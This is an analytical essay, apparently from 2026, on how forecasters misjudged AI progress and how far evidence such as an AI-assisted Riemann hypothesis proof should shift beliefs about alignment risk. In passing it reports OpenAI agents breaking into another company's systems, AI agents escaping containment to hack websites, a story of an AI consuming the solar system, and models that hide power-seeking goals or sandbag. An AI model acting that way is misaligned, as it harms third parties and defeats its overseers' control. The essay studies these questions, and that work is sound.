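Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes overwhelmingly capable very quickly, from 30% to 50%. That would be bad news for his approach to alignment, which needs each system to be only slightly more capable than its overseer. But he called his Olympiad forecast an intuition about "a field I haven't ever worked in" and didn't think it bore much on deep facts about intelligence. By 2025, one commenter could no longer remember which views about AI the bet was meant to test.

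### How different groups did

Bets between two people are weak evidence of who forecasts AI well in general. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd says anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

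| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
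| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives several reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread early scores. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% in one period and keeps doubling reaches 64% after five periods, but someone who expects another two points each period predicts 12%.

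His mistake about mathematics was different. He gave AI only a 7% chance of a result like the Navier–Stokes proof by December 2027 because he assumed a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Ruthenis made a similar assumption, and presumably so did many of the researchers who said 2054.

Forecasters continued to underestimate the pace of AI progress in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January, one of which already looked too conservative by early March.

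However, Todd thinks most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic growth by now. People who expected AI to replace workers quickly have often been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five famous forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as misses, all of which had overestimated AI. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. His premise was that a radiologist's job consists mainly of reading scans. The other misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

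### What a bad forecast says about its author

Superforecasters' excellent records didn't help them much in forecasting AI. A poor record might be equally uninformative, and people have argued at length about whether that is true of Yudkowsky's. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, warned readers not to give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe more weight than the views of other thoughtful people who had studied the subject for years.

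Garfinkel listed forecasts that had gone badly. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001, he hoped his own small team would build a superhuman AI, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with a handful of deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then rapidly improve itself. His reasons included that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte and that a small change in the brain's design seemed to separate people from chimpanzees.

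Yudkowsky's premise that insight would matter far more than scale failed. AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. Hanson also made a bad mistake in praising Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end. It is still unclear whether AI will eventually improve as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's method. He argued that most people have no embarrassing record because they never made big claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk long before most people. Ngo thought readers should correct for his overconfidence and still take his general outlook seriously. Garfinkel replied that a person can have original ideas without assigning reliable probabilities.

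Ngo also thought the probabilities mattered less than Garfinkel supposed. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind a research group, and everyone else gives them 10%. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives him 30% of the weight gets

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2

This is twice the figure you get by ignoring him, and Ngo thought that a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision in such an uncertain field. Rohin Shah disagreed. He argued that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent pandemics matters in only one future in 10,000, but if the risk is below 50%, it matters in most futures. Ngo replied that Shah had used Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk but left out his view that money can do very little about AI.

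In his later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel admitted that he hadn't properly supported his main claim and had used the first examples that came to mind. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. When one critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, Garfinkel replied that few teenagers decide a technology will soon kill everyone and then start an organisation to deal with it.

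Garfinkel's evidence is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but it has little bearing on Yudkowsky's arguments. Readers can judge whether a crowd of one-day agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation by examining the premises, whatever Yudkowsky believed in 1999. A forecaster's record matters most when they give a probability and readers can't check the reasoning behind it.

### Naming a test in advance

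Forecasters can build a track record only if they say what would prove them wrong. A commenter on *A Bear Case* asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, and he pointed to a list of observations. The commenter complained that the list amounted to waiting until language models were already general intelligences, with no intermediate steps.

Another commenter defended the list, arguing that people once wrongly thought only a general intelligence could play excellent chess, so a cautious sceptic should choose tests very close to general intelligence itself. The commenter admitted that with such tests, nobody may see general intelligence coming until the last moment. Others suggested intermediate tests, such as playing new computer games against average people, finding and completing freelance jobs, or earning a degree at an online university.

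Pessimists' views about alignment can be just as hard to test. Soares couldn't name in advance the thresholds that might change his mind. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar criticism of Christiano's expectation that AI will progress smoothly, arguing that after any breakthrough someone can choose a measure and a period that make it fit a straight line. This is a fair complaint about explanations after the event, and it applies equally to people who find a sudden jump in every graph.

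In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. But Todd notes that Marcus also dismissed a bold 2025 forecast about AI and mathematics by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee what happened. Marcus chose and graded the predictions on his list himself, and a forecaster's score depends heavily on which predictions are included.

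### Errors of timing and errors of mechanism

When a forecast gets only the date wrong, the forecaster can often keep the reasons behind it. Todd, for example, expected the methods of early 2025 to keep working through 2028. So far they have, but progress has been faster than he expected.

LeCun, Bender and Koller, and Ruthenis each made a wrong assumption about how something works, which affects every other claim that rests on it. LeCun's formula can't support his view that language models are uncontrollable, although they may be uncontrollable for other reasons. Yudkowsky's belief that powerful AI would need little computing power made it plausible that a small team could take the world by surprise. That scenario is less likely if developers need huge data centres. His claim that an AI can understand people's wishes without caring about them doesn't depend on how much computing power the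 AI uses.

The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart, because anyone whose prediction hasn't come true can say that it is only late. The demonstrations of divided work that Christiano expected by about 2020 might still come, or hard problems might not divide as he hoped. One useful sign is whether changing a number fixes the forecast. Todd's forecasts improved after he stopped splitting the difference between the old trend and the new one. Ruthenis can't repair his account of mathematics by moving a date, because he had expected language models to stay close to solutions they had already seen.

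## How far a surprise should move belief, with the Riemann hypothesis as the example

When a premise fails, people should believe the conclusion less, but how much less depends on what else supports it. We can calculate this with probability theory. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, except for real people's forecasts.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a hypothesis with a probability of 75% has odds of 3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, anyone who learns something new should multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

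new odds = old odds × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

Suppose someone gives even odds that an argument for alignment failing is sound. Then an AI system does something that was nine times as probable if the argument is unsound as if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is 1/9, so the odds become 1 to 9 and the probability that the argument is sound falls from 50% to 10%.

The probability that alignment will fail falls by much less, because it could also fail for reasons the argument never mentioned. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.9 if the argument is sound and 0.3 if it isn't. Before the surprise, the total is

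0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

and afterwards it is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

Even a complete refutation would leave the estimate at 0.30. Lowering it from 0.60 to nearly nothing assumes that this argument was the only reason to worry. Anyone who keeps their estimate at 0.60 can't have been relying on the argument.

### The proof and the forecasts before it

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a million is at most about 550, and that limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

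On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof checkers. In the announcement, which Zvi quotes at length, Alpöge describes finding two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof is therefore stronger evidence about what a model can do with an expert steering it than about what it can do alone.

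Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the predicted date was in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Zvi warns that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. According to Häggström, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before the proof. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

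An earlier result from Claude had given some warning. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the result brought nobody closer to proving the hypothesis, but was AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. Readers who noticed only the lack of progress towards a proof would have missed a reason to expect more.

Claude's forecast was worse than the superforecasters'. It gave a probability of 0.05% for a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later reviewed its mistakes and found that the biggest was not treating the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days if they have heard that something is going on.

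### Surprising evidence and informative evidence

An event with a probability of 0.05% is about as surprising as 11 heads in a row. But under Bayes' rule, its effect on belief depends only on how its probability differs between hypotheses. If the proof had a 0.05% chance of arriving in that window whether or not anyone can align superhuman AI, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the proof should not change beliefs about alignment.

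The same proof can be very informative about a different question. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. After the announcement, the price on a prediction market for someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. A move from 5% to 50% raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, so the traders behaved as if the Riemann proof were 19 times as probable in a world where P versus NP is settled by then as in one where it isn't.

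Zvi called this an overreaction, but he also thought the old price had been too low. If it should have been 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 6 would have been enough to raise it to 50%. A big change of mind often partly corrects an old mistake, so its size is a poor measure of how strong the new evidence is.

People can also easily overrate evidence that fits a favourite theory if they don't ask how well it fits the rival. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. *o3 oh my* quotes the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who thought o3 made Christiano's work on dividing up thinking more relevant. o3 did show that a model can achieve a lot by working through many steps. But OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, so its success was about equally likely whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right about ignorant agents who each have one day.

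### Yudkowsky's warning sign

After the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis had been "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", meaning an early warning, for three decades. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI.

It matters that people named the problem beforehand. Suppose there are 20 famous open problems, each with a 5% chance of happening to suit today's AI. The chance that at least one falls is

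1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

so a headline about some famous problem would mean little. The chance that one particular problem falls is still only 5%. Yudkowsky made this point himself, saying that after earlier results people could reasonably wonder whether AI was picking off the problems that happened to be easy for it.

He somewhat overstated how unique this warning sign was. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) confirms that Yudkowsky had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a dangerous threshold. In 2024, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland also said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". But other people chose other problems. Häggström remembered the blogger Scott Alexander using the Riemann hypothesis as an example in 2019, then looked it up and found that Alexander had written about P versus NP. If people had named six problems between them, the chance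 that at least one would be solved by luck rises from 5% for a single problem to about 26%.

The Riemann hypothesis is known in AI safety partly for the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a story that may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and that Nick Bostrom retold in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns the whole solar system into computers to work on the proof, killing everyone. The hypothesis is just an example of a harmless request, and the danger comes from a machine whose only goal is to fulfill it. The fact that Claude hasn't done this is no evidence against the story, because Claude couldn't have done it.

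Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the work of getting there is already done at 15%, and the same machines can do the rest. The comparison assumes that AI capable of mathematics at this level is most of the way to doing AI research, and that the same methods will take it the rest of the way. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Epoch's October test, in which models failed to invent a good training method, is some evidence against the comparison's assumption.

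Another objection is that a problem which falls early may simply have been easier than people thought. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is much stronger than expected and, independently, a 20% chance that the problem is much easier than expected, and that a proof appears if either is true. The chance of a proof is then 36%, and once it appears, the probability that AI is unexpectedly strong rises to

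0.20 / 0.36 ≈ 56%

If mathematicians then discover that the problem was easy after all, the probability falls back to 20%, because the easiness fully explains the proof.

Soares accepted this reasoning but replied that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding far more efficient AI algorithms might be too. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the objection comforting, though it works only if the two kinds of research are hard for similar reasons.

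Warning signs have also often been unreliable. After o3 was announced, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said people had often claimed that a test required superintelligence, then been underwhelmed by the model that passed it. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that AI will soon be able to run its own research, and thinks the proof had a 90% chance of appearing by now if so. If they thought it had only a 3% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 30 and the probability rises to 91%. If Brown's observation leads them to raise the 3% to 30%, the ratio is 3 and the probability still doubles to 50%.

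### Snider's case for optimism

Yudkowsky's post is about what AI will be able to do. Snider accepts his claims about that and agrees that little time is left, but he denies that the proof should make anyone think catastrophe is more likely.

One of Snider's reasons is that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world. He calls this order lucky, since the companies are training for both abilities. A commenter asked how research differs from such independence, apart from not involving robots. The distinction is hard to maintain, because Snider also praises Claude as trustworthy enough to work unsupervised for weeks on someone's computer.

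He also points out that Soares's sharp left turn hasn't happened. Claude went from being "a nice, but dim guy in a chatroom" to a superhuman mathematician and still behaved well. Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had said that the problem was beyond it or talked him into trying something easier, but it kept working. It also didn't break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider concludes that AI may be able to do alignment research, since a model that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network.

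The proof shows that Claude didn't secretly hold back on this problem, because a model that had held back wouldn't have produced one. It is harder to draw the same conclusion about alignment research, because nobody has a program that rejects bad explanations of a neural network's goals the way Lean rejects bad proofs.

Snider's evidence also comes from one project, and other systems have behaved worse. He mentions the security measures that followed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. An honest calculation has to include both events. If good behaviour like Claude's is 0.625 times as probable when alignment is intractable, and a break-in like OpenAI's is 1.5 times as probable, then together they give

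0.625 × 1.5 ≈ 0.94

and even odds barely move, to about 48%. This treats the two events as independent, which is a simplification, but anyone who counts only Claude or only the break-in will get a much more dramatic answer.

### Less time and better evidence at once

Both readings of the proof can be right, because they concern different parts of the same calculation. Suppose alignment is either intractable, in which case developers will fail whatever they do, or tractable, in which case they have a 60% chance of solving it in time. At even odds, the total risk is

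1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

Suppose a strong and apparently well-behaved system now arrives, and that this had a probability of 0.5 if alignment is intractable and 0.8 if it is tractable. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so the probability that alignment is intractable falls from 0.50 to about 0.38. If nothing else changed, the total risk would fall to 0.63.

But the system's strength also means that developers have less time. If their chance of solving a tractable problem drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the total becomes

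1 − 0.62 × 0.4 ≈ 0.75

So the risk has risen even though alignment now looks easier. The total risk would be unchanged if the chance of solving the problem dropped only to about 0.49. If Snider is right that AI can do much of the alignment research, the chance of solving it could rise. At 0.7, the total risk would fall to 0.57.

The commenter Random Developer replied to Snider that everything depends on whether there is anything for an automated alignment researcher to find. He suspects that alignment strong enough to constrain a superintelligence doesn't exist. In that case the proof marks a dangerous new ability and brings little benefit, since a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would be a superb assistant for building the next model. He admitted that this was an intuition with no real argument behind it, but the same calculation shows how much it matters whether he is right.

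| Starting probability that alignment is intractable | Risk before the proof | Risk after, if time runs short (0.4) | Risk after, if AI helps with alignment (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Random Developer is right that a pessimist has little reason to celebrate. But if time runs short, the risk rises most, from 0.46 to 0.63, for someone who thinks alignment is probably solvable (the top row). Optimists about alignment therefore have a stronger reason than pessimists to be alarmed by fast progress. Random Developer favours a pause, and says that a well-behaved mathematical AI would be excellent news if people stopped pushing capabilities so quickly and put massive resources into alignment.

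### Whether anything before superintelligence can count against the pessimists

Critics of Yudkowsky complain that bad news seems to strengthen his theory, but good news never seems to weaken it. He has long argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Today's systems rarely try to take over anything, but his defenders say the theory never predicted they would, because a system too weak to win has no reason to try.

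The probability rules put a limit on this answer. Before anyone looks at a piece of evidence, the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the old probability. Yudkowsky himself named this rule conservation of expected evidence. In the example with the well-behaved system, there was a 65% chance of seeing good behaviour, which lowers the probability of intractability to 0.385, and a 35% chance of not seeing it, which raises the probability to 0.714:

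0.65 × 0.385 + 0.35 × 0.714 ≈ 0.50

Anyone who would have become more pessimistic after bad behaviour must therefore become less pessimistic after good behaviour, though the two changes needn't be the same size. Someone who strongly expects good behaviour should change their view only a little when they see it, but a lot if they see bad behaviour instead.

This doesn't force Yudkowsky to treat today's models as evidence about superintelligence. He can say that their behaviour is equally probable whether he is right or wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. But then he can't count their misbehaviour as evidence for his view. A pessimist who cites the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of what is coming has to accept that a year without break-ins would have been a good sign. Yudkowsky can still treat the Riemann proof as a warning, since that warning was about capability and timing.

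A vague prediction can also become less probable gradually. Soares can't say at what level of ability the sharp left turn will come. Suppose it is equally likely to come at any of ten levels, AI has passed three of them without one, and the theory started at 50%. If the theory is true, there was a 70% chance of getting this far without a sharp left turn, compared with 100% if it is false, so the theory's probability falls to about 41%. After six levels it would be 29%, and after nine it would be 9%. Soares could reply that nearly all the danger lies in the last level or two, so today's good behaviour hardly counts against his theory, but he would have to say so before AI reaches those levels.

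### How other assumptions absorb a failed prediction

The critics have a better argument than pointing to today's good behaviour. Today's models make many mistakes, so if they wanted power and were waiting for a chance to take it, some of them should wrongly conclude that the chance had come. At least, researchers who look inside them should often find them thinking about taking power.

Suppose a power-seeking model makes a hopeless attempt to take over in one of every million long tasks. In ten million tasks, people should see about ten attempts, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. Seeing none would then be very strong evidence against the theory. But if models make such attempts only once in a billion tasks, the chance of seeing none is 99%, so seeing none would be almost no evidence against it. The theory doesn't specify the rate, so a defender can always explain the lack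 of attempts by saying that the rate is very low.

A theory makes predictions only with the help of other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to all our beliefs about the world.

When a prediction fails, people who are more confident in the theory than in the assumption will reasonably blame the assumption. Suppose someone gives the theory a 90% chance of being true and the assumption a 60% chance, independently, and the prediction was certain to succeed if both were true. If failure was equally likely in all the other cases, they should now give the theory a 78% chance and the assumption 13%. Someone who started with the two figures reversed should now give the theory only 13%. Both have updated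 correctly, which is part of why the argument about today's models is so hard to settle.

Astronomy shows when such a rescue is reasonable. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that astronomers knew about every planet, and calculated where an unknown one would have to be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it didn't exist. Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

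Both rescues were respectable because they told astronomers where to look, but some recent rescues by AI sceptics don't offer that kind of guidance. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the proof, that AI still can't be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. AI can't pass that test this year whatever it does because, as Häggström replied, a question needs years to become that famous, and AI has been doing independent research in mathematics for less than a year.

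Pessimists can also defend their argument legitimately, by making a new prediction that researchers can test. If they think models hide their ambitions because the models know they would lose, they can predict what researchers should find inside a model that believes it would win.

### What makes a test severe

A theory can agree with a lot of evidence without ever having been at risk of being refuted. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the error if the claim were false. Mayo criticizes Bayesian methods, and she uses severity to judge tests rather than to calculate the probability of a theory. But in Bayesian terms, a false claim would have a low probability of passing a severe test.

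At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked Häggström whether a person or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. He bet on AI, and said that if anything happened soon, AI would probably be involved. He was right, but he didn't predict when it would be solved, so the years of waiting that most people expected wouldn't have counted against his prediction. He would still have been wrong if the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, who was writing his own proof without AI, had finished it in the summer. Masullo had shown a draft to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but his 900-page manuscript is unfinished and still has problems.

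The same standard applies to Claude's good behaviour. The claim that Claude could do the mathematics passed an extremely severe test, because Lean would almost certainly have rejected a wrong proof. But Claude had no real chance to seize power, so there was no comparable test of whether it would behave well if it had one.

Researchers could make tests of hidden goals more severe by planting some. Suppose one team secretly trains 20 models to pursue goals of their own, and another team's tools find the goal in 19 of them. The tools also raise a false alarm on one honest model in ten. If an ordinary model had a 20% chance of hiding a goal, and the tools find nothing, then the odds become

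0.25 × 0.05 / 0.90 ≈ 0.014

and the chance drops to about 1.4%. With tools that caught only one planted goal in ten, it would still be 20%, because an honest model and a deceptive one would pass equally often.

A pessimist can object that a goal may be harder to find if it arises by itself than if researchers planted it. The objection is fair, but it is also an assumption of the kind Duhem described. If the pessimist states it before the test, the researchers can try to plant goals that are harder to find.

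### Writing down what each premise forbids

Some of this trouble comes from deciding what evidence means only after seeing it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and worked together to hack websites, and when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He complains that now that these things have happened, people say nobody ever denied they would, and pick a new event to wait for.

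It is easy to forget a remark from a conversation, and harder to get around a dated list. Anyone who holds a pessimistic or an optimistic argument about AI can write down its premises separately, and next to each one an observation that the premise makes unlikely. Four of the premises in the dispute about alignment might look like this:

| Premise | What it makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| A training loop needs an outside judge to keep improving | A model trained only on agreement with itself keeps improving for many rounds on problems with known answers |
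| Ignorant agents with one day each can't invent an advanced method while understanding it | Copies of a model that has never read any calculus invent Hessian-free optimisation, and can explain what each part is for |
| Ability carries over to new situations better than good behaviour does | After similar training, good behaviour carries over to very different tasks as well as skill does |
| Capable models hide bad goals until they can win | Tools that reliably find planted goals keep finding none in ordinary models |

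For each observation, the list should give its probability if the premise is true and its probability if the premise is false. If the two are nearly the same, the observation is a bad test, however dramatic it would be. The list should also state the assumptions that connect the premise to the observation, such as how often a power-seeking model would misjudge its chances. People can still blame these assumptions later, but writing them down beforehand shows what they believed before they had a result to explain away.

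The last entry should be how much the conclusion would change if the premise failed. For Yudkowsky's one-day agents, the answer might be that Christiano's plan would look much more promising but the danger from reinforcement learning would stay the same, because the premise was only about Christiano's plan. Someone who had written that down in 2018 would have known how to interpret the Riemann proof. The proof would not have changed the entry on one-day agents, because Claude had read plenty of calculus.
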